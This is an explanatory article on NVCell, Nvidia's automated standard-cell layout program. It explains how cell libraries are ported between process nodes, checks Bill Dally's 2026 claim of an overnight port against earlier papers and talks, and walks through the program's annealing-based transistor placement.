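# NVCell (reported as "NB-Cell"), Nvidia's tool for porting standard cell libraries overnight

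## What is a standard cell library, and what does porting one involve?

NVCell is a program that Nvidia, the American maker of graphics processors (GPUs), uses to draw the layouts of standard cells. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit, such as a logic gate or a flip-flop (which stores one bit), that engineers reuse many times across a digital chip. A cell library is the full set of these cells for one manufacturing process. Every few years chip factories introduce a new generation of process, or node, named by a nominal size such as 5nm or 3nm. Cells drawn for the old node do not fit the new one, so the library has to be redone, which chip designers call porting. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in March 2026 that a program does this overnight on one GPU, where eight people used to need about ten months.

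### How a chip comes out of a library

Engineers almost always design a digital chip by describing the behaviour they want in a hardware description language, rather than drawing it transistor by transistor. A synthesis program then translates the description into a list of cells and the wires between them. *Netlist*, a lecture at ETH Zurich (Benini and Gürkaynak, 2026), lists 40,091 standard cells and 43,191 wires for a chip from the students' exercises.

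In principle, a two-input NAND gate and a flip-flop are enough to build any digital circuit, but real libraries are much bigger. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021), the first paper on Nvidia's program, mentions thousands of cells per node. Many of these implement the same logic function at different drive strengths. Larger transistors deliver more current and so switch a long wire faster, but they take more area and power and put a heavier load on the preceding gate. The synthesis program picks the version that suits each place in the circuit.

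A wider choice of cells can help a chip reach its target speed in less area. In *Standard Cell Library Design and Optimization Methodology for ASAP7 PDK*, a study from the processor company Arm, Xu, Shah and colleagues (2018) built the same small processor from a stripped-down library and from a fuller one with cells of the same height. At a target speed of 1 GHz, signals on the slowest path of the stripped-down version arrived 92 picoseconds late, and the cells took up 1,936 square micrometres. With the fuller library, signals arrived on time and the cells took up 1,647 square micrometres.

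Once the list of cells exists, another program places them side by side in long horizontal rows. A metal rail with the supply voltage (VDD) runs along one edge of each row and a ground rail (GND) along the other. Every second row is upside down so that neighbouring rows can share a rail. The program works from an abstract of each cell, which leaves out the transistors and gives the outline, the positions of the pins (the metal shapes where outside wires connect) and the areas that outside wires must avoid.

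### Inside a cell

Digital chips use two kinds of transistor, PMOS and NMOS. Both are switches. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current can flow between the other two, the source and the drain. An NMOS transistor conducts when its gate voltage is high, and a PMOS transistor conducts when it is low. In a standard cell, the PMOS transistors sit in one row beside the VDD rail and pull the output up to a logical 1. The NMOS transistors sit in a second row beside the ground rail and pull the output down to 0.

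Each row is a horizontal strip of treated silicon called the diffusion. Vertical gate lines cross the strips at regular intervals. A transistor forms wherever a gate line crosses a strip, with its source on one side of the line and its drain on the other. A gate line usually crosses both strips, so the same input controls a PMOS and an NMOS transistor. The distance between adjacent gate lines is the gate pitch, and each position for a gate line is a gate column.

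The wiring lies on top. In the scheme that Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2026), in *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration*, use for nodes below 7nm, the lowest metal layer, M0, has horizontal wires, M1 above it has vertical ones, and M2 is horizontal again. Vias, which are small vertical plugs of metal, join one layer to the next. Wires can't go just anywhere on a layer: they keep to evenly spaced lanes, the routing tracks. (Some processes have no M0, and in those M1 does most of the wiring inside the cell.)

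### A two-input NAND gate

A NAND gate has two inputs, A and B, and an output Y that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. It needs four transistors. A netlist is the list of a circuit's transistors and of the connections between them, without positions, and for the NAND gate it is short:

| Transistor | Type | Gate | Source and drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | PMOS | A | VDD and Y |
| P2 | PMOS | B | VDD and Y |
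| N1 | NMOS | A | Y and X |
| N2 | NMOS | B | X and GND |

X is an internal point with no outside connection. The two PMOS transistors are in parallel, so either can pull Y up. The two NMOS transistors are in series, so Y reaches ground only when both conduct.

Now place them. P1 and N1 both have A on their gates, so they go on one gate line, one above the other, and P2 and N2 go on the next. From left to right, with the gate lines in parentheses, the two strips then look like this:

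```
PMOS row:   VDD (A)  Y  (B) VDD
NMOS row:    Y  (A)  X  (B) GND
```

The two transistors in the PMOS row share the region marked Y, and the two in the NMOS row share the region marked X. This is called diffusion sharing, and it works only if the adjoining regions belong to the same connection in the netlist. The cell needs two gate columns.

Suppose instead that N1 faces the other way, with its source and drain swapped. The circuit is the same, but the region to the right of gate A is now Y, and the region to the left of gate B is still X. If the two touched, the output would be shorted to the internal point. The strip therefore needs a gap, a diffusion break, and the usual way to make one is to leave a dummy gate there, a gate line that controls nothing:

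```
PMOS row:   VDD (A)  Y  (dummy)  Y  (B) VDD
NMOS row:    X  (A)  Y  (dummy)  X  (B) GND
```

The PMOS row did not need a break, but it gets longer too, because gate line B runs straight through both rows. X is also now in two separate places, so a metal wire has to join them, taking up a track that another connection might have used.

Cheng, Kahng and their co-authors put the count into a formula:

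width = max(w_P, w_N) + b × p

Here w_P and w_N are the total widths of the transistors in the two rows, b is the number of diffusion breaks and p is the gate pitch. If each transistor is one pitch wide, the first NAND layout is 2 + 0 = 2 pitches wide and the second is 2 + 1 = 3. A real cell also needs isolation from its neighbours at both ends. If it shares one dummy gate with the cell on each side, that adds one pitch in total, so the widths become three and four pitches, and the second layout is a third wider. Older processes put two dummy gates at a break to keep the transistors on either side uniform. WikiChip describes the later change to a single dummy gate, which removes an inactive gate pitch. With two dummy gates, the same layouts would take four and six pitches.

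The best order is obvious for a NAND gate, but much less obvious for a cell with twenty or thirty transistors. Xu and colleagues treat the ordering as a graph problem, in which every connection in the netlist is a point and every transistor is a line between two points. A path that runs along each line exactly once, called an Euler path, gives an order of transistors without any break. The PMOS and NMOS rows each need such a path, and the inputs have to come in the same order on both. The order A, B works for the NAND gate. A multiplexer, a cell that passes on one of two inputs, has no unbroken arrangement, so the designers have to decide where to put the breaks.

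It may also be possible to change the netlist. *TOPCELL* (2026) describes a five-input gate whose original transistor connections forced gaps and a dummy gate into the layout. Reconnecting the transistors in a logically equivalent way let more of them share diffusion, which made the cell smaller.

### Why width stands for area

Cells in a row must be equally tall to share power rails, so a library has one fixed height. For example, the cells in ETH's student-built library for a 130nm process are 3.36 micrometres high, which is eight tracks. Some cells, especially at the newest nodes, span two or more rows, so their height is a multiple of the standard one. At a fixed height, a cell with 10% more gate columns has 10% more area, so designers compare widths.

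The number of columns matters more than it used to because columns have nearly stopped getting narrower. In *Scaling Standard Cell Layout Using Track Height Compression and Design Technology Co-Optimization*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues cite an industry roadmap in which the gate pitch levels off at about 40 nanometres. Removing a column from a cell also saves space every time the chip uses that cell, which may be many thousands of times for a common gate.

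A cell's quality is usually measured by its power, performance (in practice, delay) and area, together called PPA, and improving one often worsens another. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130 nm Developed by Students* (Castañeda, Recchioni and colleagues, 2026) compares the ETH library with the one supplied for the same process. In a test circuit that multiplies matrices, the students' cells took 35% less area and used 39% less energy, but the shortest workable clock period was 3% longer. Castañeda and colleagues attribute the savings to smaller transistors. Two libraries for the same process can therefore differ in area by about a third, so a port that produces working cells may still be a poor one.

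### The steps of a port

| Step | What comes out of it | Layout? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Take in the factory's rules and device models | A working set-up for the new process | No |
| 2. Choose cell height and tracks | The frame that every cell must fit | No |
| 3. Size the transistors | A netlist with sizes | No |
| 4. Placement | Position and orientation of each transistor | Yes |
| 5. Routing | The metal wires and vias | Yes |
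| 6. DRC and LVS | A clean cell, or a list of errors | Test of the layout |
| 7. Extract parasitics | A netlist that includes the wires' electrical effects | No |
| 8. Characterization | Tables of timing and power | No |
| 9. Check pin access, try the cells in a chip | Cells ready for chip designers | Partly |

The factory supplies a process design kit, a set of files that define the layers, geometric rules and electrical behaviour of the new transistors. Engineers can work directly from the rules, but a layout program needs them in a form it can compute with. Hougardy, Klotz and colleagues from the University of Bonn and IBM report in *Optimal Transistor-Level Layout of Single- and Multi-Row Cells for 2nm and Beyond* that adapting their program to an industrial node used to take months and now takes a few weeks.

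Choosing a cell height means trading density against speed. In modern transistors the current often flows through thin upright fins of silicon, and a taller cell has room for more of them. Xu and colleagues considered two heights for ASAP7, a model 7nm process for research. Cells nine tracks high had room for four fins per transistor and eight M1 tracks for signals, while cells 7.5 tracks high had room for three fins and 5.5 signal tracks. With the fuller libraries, the test processor at 0.5 GHz occupied 1,133 square micrometres in short cells and 1,361 in tall ones, but at 0.9 GHz and above only the tall cells met their timing. Some companies make several libraries, each of which needs its own set of layouts. Intel had three for its 10nm process, as WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2018* reports, and the tallest packed logic two thirds as densely as the shortest.

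The next step is to choose new transistor sizes. The old ones don't carry over because the new PMOS and NMOS transistors differ in strength. Each transistor has a whole number of fins, so simple gates have few combinations to try. For the NAND gate in the shorter library, Xu and colleagues simulated all four combinations of two or three fins for the PMOS pair and two or three for the NMOS pair. They kept the one whose output rose and fell at the closest speeds. These results were the starting point for complex cells, which still needed tuning by hand.

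Next comes layout, which consists of placement and routing, the two steps that NVCell automates. Placement sets the order of the transistors, which way each one faces, and where the breaks go. Routing makes the connections listed in the netlist, preferably without M2, because the wires between cells need that layer. If routing fails, the designer often has to redo the placement. *NVCell 2* (Ho, Ho et al.), a set of slides on the second version of Nvidia's program, describes cell layout in 2023 as mostly manual work that took a few months per library.

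The layout then goes through two tests. A design rule check (DRC) finds places where the layout breaks the factory's geometric rules, such as wires too close together. Layout versus schematic (LVS) identifies the transistors and connections that the drawn shapes form and compares them with the intended netlist. The two don't have to match exactly. In a larger NAND gate, where each transistor consists of several parallel fingers, the internal point X can occur in several places, and a wire between them may never carry any current. Hougardy and colleagues leave such wires out, and industrial LVS tools can accept the result. A cell that passes both tests is usually called *clean*. *ReLay* (2026), a study of moving analog layouts between processes, also requires every device to keep its drawn size for a migration to count as verified.

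Missing a design rule can cause many violations because a chip repeats each cell many times. In *AutoDRI*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) laid out a set of cells twice, once with a full list of rules and once with some missing, and then assembled an image encoder of 52,557 cells from each set. The metal inside the cells produced 168,410 rule violations in the version with missing rules and none in the other.

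The speed of a clean cell is still unknown, because its wires have parasitic resistance and capacitance that the netlist leaves out. Benini and Gürkaynak point out that on modern chips, the wires have more capacitance than the gates. Extraction software computes the parasitics from the finished shapes. Characterization then runs the cell through a circuit simulator with many combinations of input slope and output load, and stores its delay and power in tables that chip-design software looks up. The tables have to cover more than one set of conditions. Castañeda and colleagues, for example, checked their test circuit at 25°C and 1.20 volts, at −40°C with a higher voltage and fast transistors, and at 125°C with a lower voltage and slow ones.

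Finally, engineers check whether the cell can be connected to the rest of a circuit. When Xu and colleagues laid out a multiplexer, one compact placement was useless because no wire could reach input A, so they chose an arrangement with different breaks. Hougardy and colleagues deal with this problem during routing. Their program must connect every pin to M1, and it deletes these temporary connections before it writes out the cell. Engineers also use the new cells to design a trial circuit, since some faults only appear next to other cells.

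ETH's course gives some idea of how much work all this takes by hand. Nineteen master's students produced 164 cells in a semester, starting from 39 that their teachers had prepared, and the teachers sent faulty ones back for correction. Checking the cells by hand soon took so long that the staff wrote scripts during the semester to do most of it. The cells were for a 130nm process, and all their internal wiring was on a single metal layer.

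### Why the old layouts cannot simply be shrunk

Scaling down the old drawings would avoid most of this work, and something close to that was possible for simple cells at older nodes. The textbook chapter *Multiple-Exposure-Patterning-Enhanced Digital Logic Design* follows a NAND cell from the 130nm node to 10nm and finds that its area shrank almost exactly in step with the pitches. The only exception was one gate pitch of extra width, added when factories began to require double diffusion breaks. Even so, the cell had to change shape. At 90nm, one contact layer connected the transistors to the first metal layer, but at 14nm the same connection took seven masks on four layers.

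Complex cells scaled less well. Designers used to pack them tightly by bending the diffusion around corners, staggering the transistors and spacing the gates freely. New processes ruled out these techniques one by one. According to the same chapter, the restrictions reduced the area scaling of complex logic by 20–40% compared with what the finer dimensions alone would have given. A shrunken copy of an old layout would therefore contain shapes that the factory no longer makes.

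Metal pitch has also been shrinking faster than gate pitch, so an M1 track that used to line up with a gate column may now fall between two. On Intel's 10nm process, the gate pitch was 54 nanometres and the M1 pitch was 36, so a cell's wires could be on or off the chip's M1 grid depending on where the cell was placed in its row. According to WikiChip Fuse, Intel solved this by drawing two versions of every cell, one for each alignment.

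There is also less room for wires. Hougardy and colleagues count four signal tracks and at most three routing layers in a single-row cell at 2nm. A cell that used five signal tracks at the old node needs new routing, and perhaps a new placement to make that routing possible.

The change in the rules probably causes the most trouble. There are more of them, but Ren and colleagues trace most of the new complexity to rules that link several shapes that used to be independent. In one rule set that Chen and colleagues worked with, a wire on the lowest metal layer must be at least 35 nanometres long, and two wires on the same track must leave 10 nanometres between their facing ends. A designer can check both rules by looking along one track. But two wires on neighbouring tracks must also run side by side for at least 50 nanometres if they overlap at all, and ends that point the same way on neighbouring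 tracks must be 22 nanometres apart. Lengthening a wire to reach the 35-nanometre minimum moves its end, which may then conflict with a wire on the next track, and fixing that conflict can create another with a third wire.

Some processes replace these rules with spacing rules for cuts, because the factory lays down continuous metal lines and then cuts them using separate masks. Chen and colleagues generated the same AND-OR-invert gate under both sets of rules. Scaling could not turn the first layout, which had short separate wires on the lowest metal layer, into the second, which had long lines with cuts across them.

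*Automatic Generation Strategy for Standard Cell Layout in DTCO Process* (2025), however, describes moving a flip-flop from 55nm to 28nm with a program that treats the cell height, the wire width and a few spacings as parameters. Both nodes are old, though, and even this port involved redoing the placement and routing and adding dummy gates, which the 55nm process had not required, on both sides of every cell.

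A single rule can change a cell's width. Hougardy and colleagues took a public set of model rules for a 3nm process, which they considered too lenient, and tightened the minimum metal area and the rules for vias. Nine of 52 cells then had to be at least one gate pitch wider. For one five-input gate, an estimate of the wiring that left out the minimum-area rule was wrong about whether the placement could be wired.

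## What did Nvidia say, and is the tool called NB-Cell or NVCell?

In mid-March 2026, Dally compared the eight people with the one GPU during a long on-stage conversation about AI with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They were speaking in San Jose at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, Dally's examples from Nvidia's own chip design start about 24 minutes into the session video. The press reported the remark in April.

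PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on* has the fullest quotation in print. Dally said Nvidia's library had about 2,500 to 3,000 cells. Porting it "used to take a team of eight people about 10 months", or 80 person-months, and with NVCell "it's overnight on one GPU". He said the program was based on reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding the results of its actions.

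Eighty person-months for that many cells works out to 31 to 38 cells per person per month, or one to two every working day. Engineers can presumably work that fast because many cells differ only in drive strength, so they can turn one layout into several instead of drawing each from scratch.

Dally also said that the results were "actually better than the human designs", as measured by cell size, power and delay, but then added more cautiously, "It matches or exceeds the human." The second claim is easier to defend, since most of the cells that Ren and colleagues generated in 2021 were exactly as wide as the hand-designed ones. Their paper gives no figures for power or delay.

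In the quoted passage, Dally did not say which process he meant, whether any cells still needed an engineer's work after the overnight run, or what machine the GPU was in. The machine matters because the 2021 version of NVCell ran on a server with ordinary processors, using up to 20 threads, and Ren and colleagues mention a GPU only for training. It is also unclear which steps of a port Dally was counting. The ten months may include sizing the transistors and characterizing the finished cells, which NVCell does not do.

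### A mishearing

The name "NB-Cell" comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* and is almost certainly a mistake. The writer was probably working by ear or from an automatic transcript, since V and B are easy to confuse in a recording and the same article spells Nvidia's ChipNeMo language model "Chip Nemo".

PC Gamer has "NVCell" in its quotation, as do the DeepLearning.AI article, Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* and SlashGear's *Nvidia Claims AI Made This 10-Month Job Accomplishable In One Night*. Nvidia's researchers have used that name since their first paper on the program in December 2020. Dally's slides for a meeting of DARPA, the US defence research agency, have "NVCell" on one page and "NV Cell" on another (Dally (2023), in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design*). A search for "NB-Cell" will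 probably find news stories and miss the papers.

Press reports changed other details too. Computer Weekly shortened the quotation and left out that the job takes one night on a single GPU. PC Gamer called NVCell an "AI agent", though Dally had called it a program. Tom's Hardware wrote that Nvidia had replaced the engineers' work with it, which goes further than the quotation does.

*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* also describes how the tool works, with a genetic algorithm proposing layouts and a reinforcement-learning agent correcting the rule violations. This description closely matches the 2021 paper, but it may or may not fit the program Nvidia runs today.

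SlashGear concluded that there "seems to be no catch", but noted that nobody knows how long NVCell took to develop. The papers alone span more than three years. All five reports rely on the same few sentences spoken on stage, so together they are no stronger evidence than the video.

### Version 2 or version 3?

Dally said, "I think we're up to NVCell 2 or 3 now." No published paper describes an NVCell 3.

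Ren first described the tool in a workshop paper in December 2020, when it already combined a genetic algorithm with reinforcement learning. A fuller paper by Ren and colleagues appeared as a preprint in July 2021 and at the Design Automation Conference (DAC) that December. Ho and colleagues presented NVCell 2 at the International Symposium on Physical Design (ISPD) in March 2023.

A year later, at the same symposium, Ho, Chandna and colleagues (2024) presented *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation*, which added a neural network that groups transistors that belong close together. The paper won the best paper award. The Nvidia researchers did not give the program a new number, and their slides list NVCell, NVCell2 and then "Proposed".

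| Date | Publication | Name | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2020 | Ren, workshop paper | NVCell | Equal or smaller area for over 75% of cells |
| July 2021, at DAC in December | Ren and colleagues | NVCell | Over 92% of more than 1,000 single-row cells clean |
| March 2023 | Ho and colleagues | NVCell 2 | 98.9% of more than 1,000 cells clean |
| March 2024 | Ho, Chandna and colleagues | No number | 100% clean at 5nm |

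Later papers do not settle the matter. *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization* (June 2024) refers to NVCell and NVCell2 but calls the layout program in its own experiments just NVCell. *TOPCELL*, which has Nvidia researchers among its authors, came out in April 2026, a month after Dally's remark. It used NVCell 2 to place and route 7,918 small test circuits under the rules of a 2nm process. Nvidia's page for NVCell 2's lead author, *Chia-Tung (Mark) Ho*, lists no publication with a 3 in its title either.

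The 2024 method is the obvious candidate for a third version, if Nvidia counts it as one internally. "3" could also be an internal release that nobody has written up. The version could affect how many cells engineers have to finish. At NVCell 2's published success rate, they would have about 33 left in a library of 3,000, and at the 2024 rate they would have none. Both rates come from a smaller library, though, so they may not hold for one that size.

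### The earlier tellings

Dally had been making this comparison for more than four years. Nvidia's *Silicon Express Lanes* covers a keynote he gave at DAC in December 2021, the same week Ren and colleagues presented NVCell there. In that account, the program did in a couple of days a job that occupied a ten-person team for months. Dally said engineers could then concentrate on "a few challenging cells that need to be designed by hand".

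Dally gave more detail in a 2022 GTC talk, which PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'* quotes at length. He said a group "on the order of 10 people" would need most of a year to port a library, whereas a couple of GPUs could do it in a few days. The program completed 92% of the cells, and people worked on the other 8%. He compared fixing design rule errors to playing an Atari game, a kind of task reinforcement learning had already done well. Tom's Hardware also covered the talk and quotes him as saying that the 92% had no design-rule or electrical-rule errors.

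By August 2023 the comparison had become less specific. In his slides for DARPA, Dally promises "super-human design and productivity" from reinforcement learning on GPUs, with NVCell as one of two examples, but gives no team size or running time.

| Occasion | By hand | With NVCell | Left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAC, December 2021 | 10 people, months | A couple of days | A few hard cells |
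| GTC, 2022 | About 10 people, most of a year | A couple of GPUs, a few days | 8% of cells |
| GTC, March 2026 | 8 people, about 10 months | One GPU, overnight | Not mentioned |

Dally's estimate of the manual work has hardly changed. Ten people for most of a year is perhaps 90 or 100 person-months, so the 2026 figure of 80 is slightly lower, and he has not been inflating the manual work to make the program look better. Nearly all of the change is in the computing time. If "a couple" of GPUs means two, "a few days" means three and a night lasts twelve hours, the computing time fell from 144 GPU-hours to 12. Those guesses could easily be off by a factor of two, but a large drop is believable because Nvidia's 2024 slides report an average speed-up of 12.7 times for the newest method.

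Dally's quotation also doesn't mention the leftover cells, which were an explicit part of the 2022 account. They made up 8% of a library of 2,500 to 3,000 cells, or 200 to 240 cells, and were presumably the hardest ones. The current version may finish every cell, as the 2024 results suggest it could, or Dally may have left out the remainder because he was making a quick point in a conversation.

Nvidia's claim about quality also grew stronger. In 2022 it said the tool produced a better design "in many cases". In 2026 it said the results were better, without that qualifier, but softened the claim in the next sentence.

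### How far to trust a remark on stage

Dally should know what the program does, since he leads Nvidia's research division of roughly 300 people and Nvidia employees wrote the NVCell papers. The papers support his main claim that software can draw nearly all the cells of a commercial library. But he was speaking from memory, as his doubt about the version number shows, at an event where Nvidia promotes its GPUs. Nobody outside the company can check how long its engineers used to take to port a library.

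Talks also tend to omit the conditions attached to a paper's figures. Dally applied the 2022 figure of 92% to "the cell library", but Ren and colleagues had counted only single-row cells, because the program that checked and converted their layouts could not yet handle taller ones. PC Gamer reports that 12% of the finished cells were smaller than the human versions, while the 2021 paper gives 15%. The 12% is close to the 11.8% that Nvidia's 2024 slides give for the original NVCell at 5nm, so the talk may have drawn on a separate set of results.

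The DARPA slides have a bigger discrepancy. Dally cites the 2021 paper in them and writes that placement by reinforcement learning is as good as an older search method on 97% of cells, but Ren and colleagues reported 84%, or 91% after retraining the program on each cell. The 97% could come from later work, but Dally doesn't cite any on the slide.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues wrote that a library takes a "few months" of mostly manual work, which does not quite match Dally's account either. They may have meant the industry in general, or only the layout step, which would take less time than a complete port. If they meant Nvidia, the company was using the program for less of its everyday work at that point than the talks of 2021 and 2022 implied.

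These remarks also don't make clear which products contain cells that NVCell drew. In 2021 Nvidia quoted Dally as saying it had used "some of these techniques" in its existing GPUs, but he had just presented several tools and did not single out NVCell. Tom's Hardware took his 2022 talk as a hint that Nvidia had ported cells automatically in a recent move from 7nm to 5nm. The 2026 quotation is in the present tense, which suggests routine use, but Dally did not name a chip.

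## How does NVCell decide where the transistors go?

Every published version of NVCell places transistors mainly by simulated annealing, a general search method from the 1980s, although Dally described the program as based on reinforcement learning. Annealing starts from a random arrangement, changes it a little at a time, and sometimes keeps a change that makes it worse. The 2021 version also had a placer trained by reinforcement learning, which was much faster than annealing and nearly as good, but the versions in Nvidia's later papers do not use it.

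### What there is to choose

NVCell stores a placement as three lists, one each for the PMOS transistors, the NMOS transistors and the pins. Ho, Ho and colleagues, in *Routability-Driven Standard Cell Layout in Advanced Nodes with Lattice Graph Routability Model*, give an example with five columns:

```
PMOS:   3   4   –   1   2
NMOS:   1   3   2   5   4
Pins:   A   –   B   C   –
```

In the first column, PMOS transistor 3 is above NMOS transistor 1, and pin A is at the same position. A dash marks an empty position. Each transistor also has a flag that records whether its source and drain are swapped.

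Even a small cell has too many possible placements to try them all. Twenty transistors in a row can be arranged in 20! orders, and a flip-flop may have two such rows. Each transistor also has two possible orientations, so there are 20! × 20! × 2^40, or about 6.5 × 10^48, placements, not counting the choices for empty places and pins.

NVCell's annealing pairs each PMOS transistor with an NMOS transistor and orders the pairs at the same time. Earlier programs often fixed the pairs first and then ordered them, but Ren and colleagues object that the two choices depend on each other. In a flip-flop, for instance, the clock signal controls several transistors in each row, so there are several reasonable ways to pair them. The best one depends on each pair's neighbours, and a program that has already fixed the pairs can't change them to suit the order.

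Other programs search exhaustively, skipping hopeless cases, or use a mathematical solver. These methods can find the best placement by the measure they use, which annealing can't guarantee. Ren and colleagues preferred annealing because it was easy to implement and could adapt to custom layout constraints. A programmer can add a constraint just by adding a penalty to the score.

### The moves and the score

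At each step the program makes one of three changes:

- A flip turns transistors around, so that source and drain trade places.
- A swap exchanges transistors or pins with others.
- A move takes them to a different position in the row.

Each change can apply to a run of neighbouring PMOS transistors, a run of NMOS transistors or a run of complete pairs. Moving a whole run allows transistors that already share diffusion to stay together. The program can also swap and move pins.

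The program then scores the new placement, and a lower score is better:

cost = w1 × width + w2 × estimated routing difficulty + w3 × constraint violations

Ren and colleagues do not publish the weights. Their third term counts violations of the process's rules for placing transistors. In Ho and colleagues' 2023 description of the same placer, the third term is the estimated wire length, so the formula may have changed.

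A change that lowers the cost always stays. If it raises the cost by Δ, it stays with probability

p = exp(−Δ / T)

where T is a number called the temperature. At a high temperature the program keeps many bad changes and wanders widely. At a low temperature it keeps almost none.

### Three moves on a small cell

An AND-OR-invert gate with inputs A, B and C is small enough to follow by hand. Its output Y is 0 when C is 1, or when A and B are both 1. It has six transistors, and W and X are internal points:

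| Transistor | Type | Gate | Source and drain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | PMOS | A | VDD and W |
| P2 | PMOS | B | VDD and W |
| P3 | PMOS | C | W and Y |
| N1 | NMOS | A | Y and X |
| N2 | NMOS | B | X and GND |
| N3 | NMOS | C | Y and GND |

This example uses a weight of 1 each for width and routing difficulty, and 2 for each constraint violation. It assumes that the process does not allow one gate line to carry two different signals, and it omits pins and the dummy gates at the ends of the cell.

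To estimate routing difficulty, NVCell represents each connection as a horizontal line from its leftmost terminal to its rightmost one and counts the lines over each column. It omits connections whose terminals are all at one position, as well as power and ground, which have their own rails. The estimate is the average of the highest count and the mean count.

Suppose the search has reached this placement:

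```
PMOS row:   W (A) VDD (dummy) VDD (B) W (dummy)  W  (C) Y
NMOS row:   X (B) GND (dummy)  Y  (A) X (dummy) GND (C) Y
```

N1 and N2 are in each other's places. Two gate lines therefore carry two signals each, and the regions in the NMOS row don't match, which forces two diffusion breaks. Swapping N1 and N2 cures all of this at once:

```
PMOS row:   W (A) VDD (B)  W  (C) Y
NMOS row:   Y (A)  X  (B) GND (C) Y
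```

The cell now has three columns, the fewest possible with three transistors in each row. But Y appears at both ends, so a wire has to run the whole length of the cell. Next, the program moves the pair with gate C to the front:

```
PMOS row:    W  (C) Y (dummy) W (A) VDD (B)  W
NMOS row:   GND (C) Y (dummy) Y (A)  X  (B) GND
```

P3 now faces the wrong way, so its Y is next to P1's W, and the cell needs a break. The cost goes up. If the program keeps this placement anyway, it can then flip P3:

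```
PMOS row:    Y  (C) W (A) VDD (B)  W
NMOS row:   GND (C) Y (A)  X  (B) GND
```

This version is three columns wide again, and no column has more than one wire over it.

| Placement | Width | Lines over each column | Routing difficulty | Violations | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 5 | 4, 4, 5, 2, 1 | 4.10 | 2 | 13.10 |
| After the swap | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.83 | 0 | 4.83 |
| After the move | 4 | 1, 2, 1, 1 | 1.63 | 0 | 5.63 |
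| After the flip | 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

A program that kept only improvements would have rejected the second change, which raises the cost by 0.79. Annealing keeps such a change about one time in five at a temperature of 0.5, and about one time in 2,700 at 0.1.

### Setting the temperature

Simple versions of annealing start at a high temperature and lower it at a fixed rate, and someone has to find a good starting temperature and rate by trial and error. NVCell uses the modified Lam schedule, which adjusts the temperature as it runs. *Variable Annealing Length and Parallelism in Simulated Annealing* (Cicirello, 2017) gives the full procedure.

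The program keeps a running average of how often it accepts a change and compares that average with a target. If it accepts too many, it lowers the temperature by 0.1%, and otherwise it raises the temperature by about the same amount. The target starts near 100%, so the search is almost random at first, and falls to 44% over the first 15% of the run. It stays at 44%, which earlier theoretical work had found to be the ideal rate, until 65% of the run is over. Then it drops towards zero, and by the end the program accepts almost nothing but improvements.

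Ren and colleagues write that this schedule needs no hyperparameter tuning (adjusting settings by hand). That is true of the temperature, but someone still has to choose the length of the run, since every stage is a fraction of it. Cicirello points out that a run planned too long for the available time spends too much of it exploring at random, while one that is too short gets stuck early. Someone also has to set the weights in the cost. If width counts for too much, the program produces narrow cells that nobody can wire.

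### Predicting whether the wires will fit

NVCell's placer estimates whether a placement is routable. Actually routing it would be the surest test, but that takes far too long to do after every change.

The one that takes less computation is the line count from the example above. Ren and colleagues combine the highest and the mean count in a weighted average and report that this works well. Some placements with good counts still failed. They had enough tracks for the wires, but some transistor terminals had no way up to M1, the lowest wiring layer in that process. The line count can't detect this, because a blocked terminal may be in a column that few wires cross.

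For these cases they trained a small neural network. It receives a short list of numbers for each column of the cell. According to Ho and colleagues' slides, there are eight:

- the number of different connections on the gates
- whether the PMOS diffusion connects on the left, and whether it does on the right
- the same two facts for the NMOS diffusion
- the number of M1 pins on the left and on the right
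- the number of connections that cross the gate line

The network is a one-dimensional convolutional network, which applies the same small calculation to each group of neighbouring columns. Max pooling then keeps only the strongest responses along the cell. This suits the problem because one blocked terminal is enough to ruin a placement, even if the rest is easy to wire. Max pooling also lets one network handle cells of different widths. The network classifies each placement as routable, routable but with design rule violations, or not routable.

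The training examples came from NVCell's own router. Ren and colleagues picked 90% of the cells at random, used annealing to produce 20 different placements of each, and tried to route them all. If they used the whole library of more than 1,000 cells, they had at least 18,000 placements. They gave the router less computing time than usual, partly to collect the data faster. This also made the network more likely to predict failure for a routable placement, because a placement that the router could have wired with more time might count as a failure in the training data. Wrongly rejecting a placement is probably the safer error, since NVCell has many others to try, whereas wrongly accepting one can leave it with a cell that it can't finish.

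The network's routability predictions were more than 92% accurate on the cells held back for testing. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the placements were routable. If 80% had been, for example, a program that always predicted "routable" would have been 80% accurate.

The network's effect on the number of cells finished is more informative. With the network, NVCell found successful layouts for an additional 9.5% of cells. If that is a share of the whole library, the success rate without the network would have been about 83% instead of over 92%. The December 2020 version, which had no such network, finished just over 75% of cells, so the network may explain about half of the improvement between the two papers.

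NVCell uses the network only in the last steps of annealing, because it takes much longer to run than the line count and using it throughout would slow the search. Early in the run, the program accepts most changes, even ones that make the layout worse, so a precise prediction would hardly affect what it does. The network is most useful near the end, when the remaining candidates are all narrow and the program has to pick out the ones the router can finish. NVCell 2 later ran a more elaborate model after every change, which made it slower.

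### Placement as a game

Annealing could take more than an hour on a complicated cell, and the network made it even slower. Ren and colleagues therefore built a second placer, which uses reinforcement learning and fills the cell from left to right. At each step it picks one PMOS and one NMOS transistor for the next column and chooses which pin to place next. If a transistor has no partner, the placer pairs it with a dummy. A cell with 20 pairs takes about 20 such steps, while annealing tries a great many complete placements.

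The placer works from a graph of the cell whose nodes are the transistors, pins and dummies. If the netlist connects two nodes, the graph has an edge in each direction between them, labeled with the kind of connection, such as gate to source. Each node lists the device's type, its number of fins, and whether the placer has already placed or flipped it.

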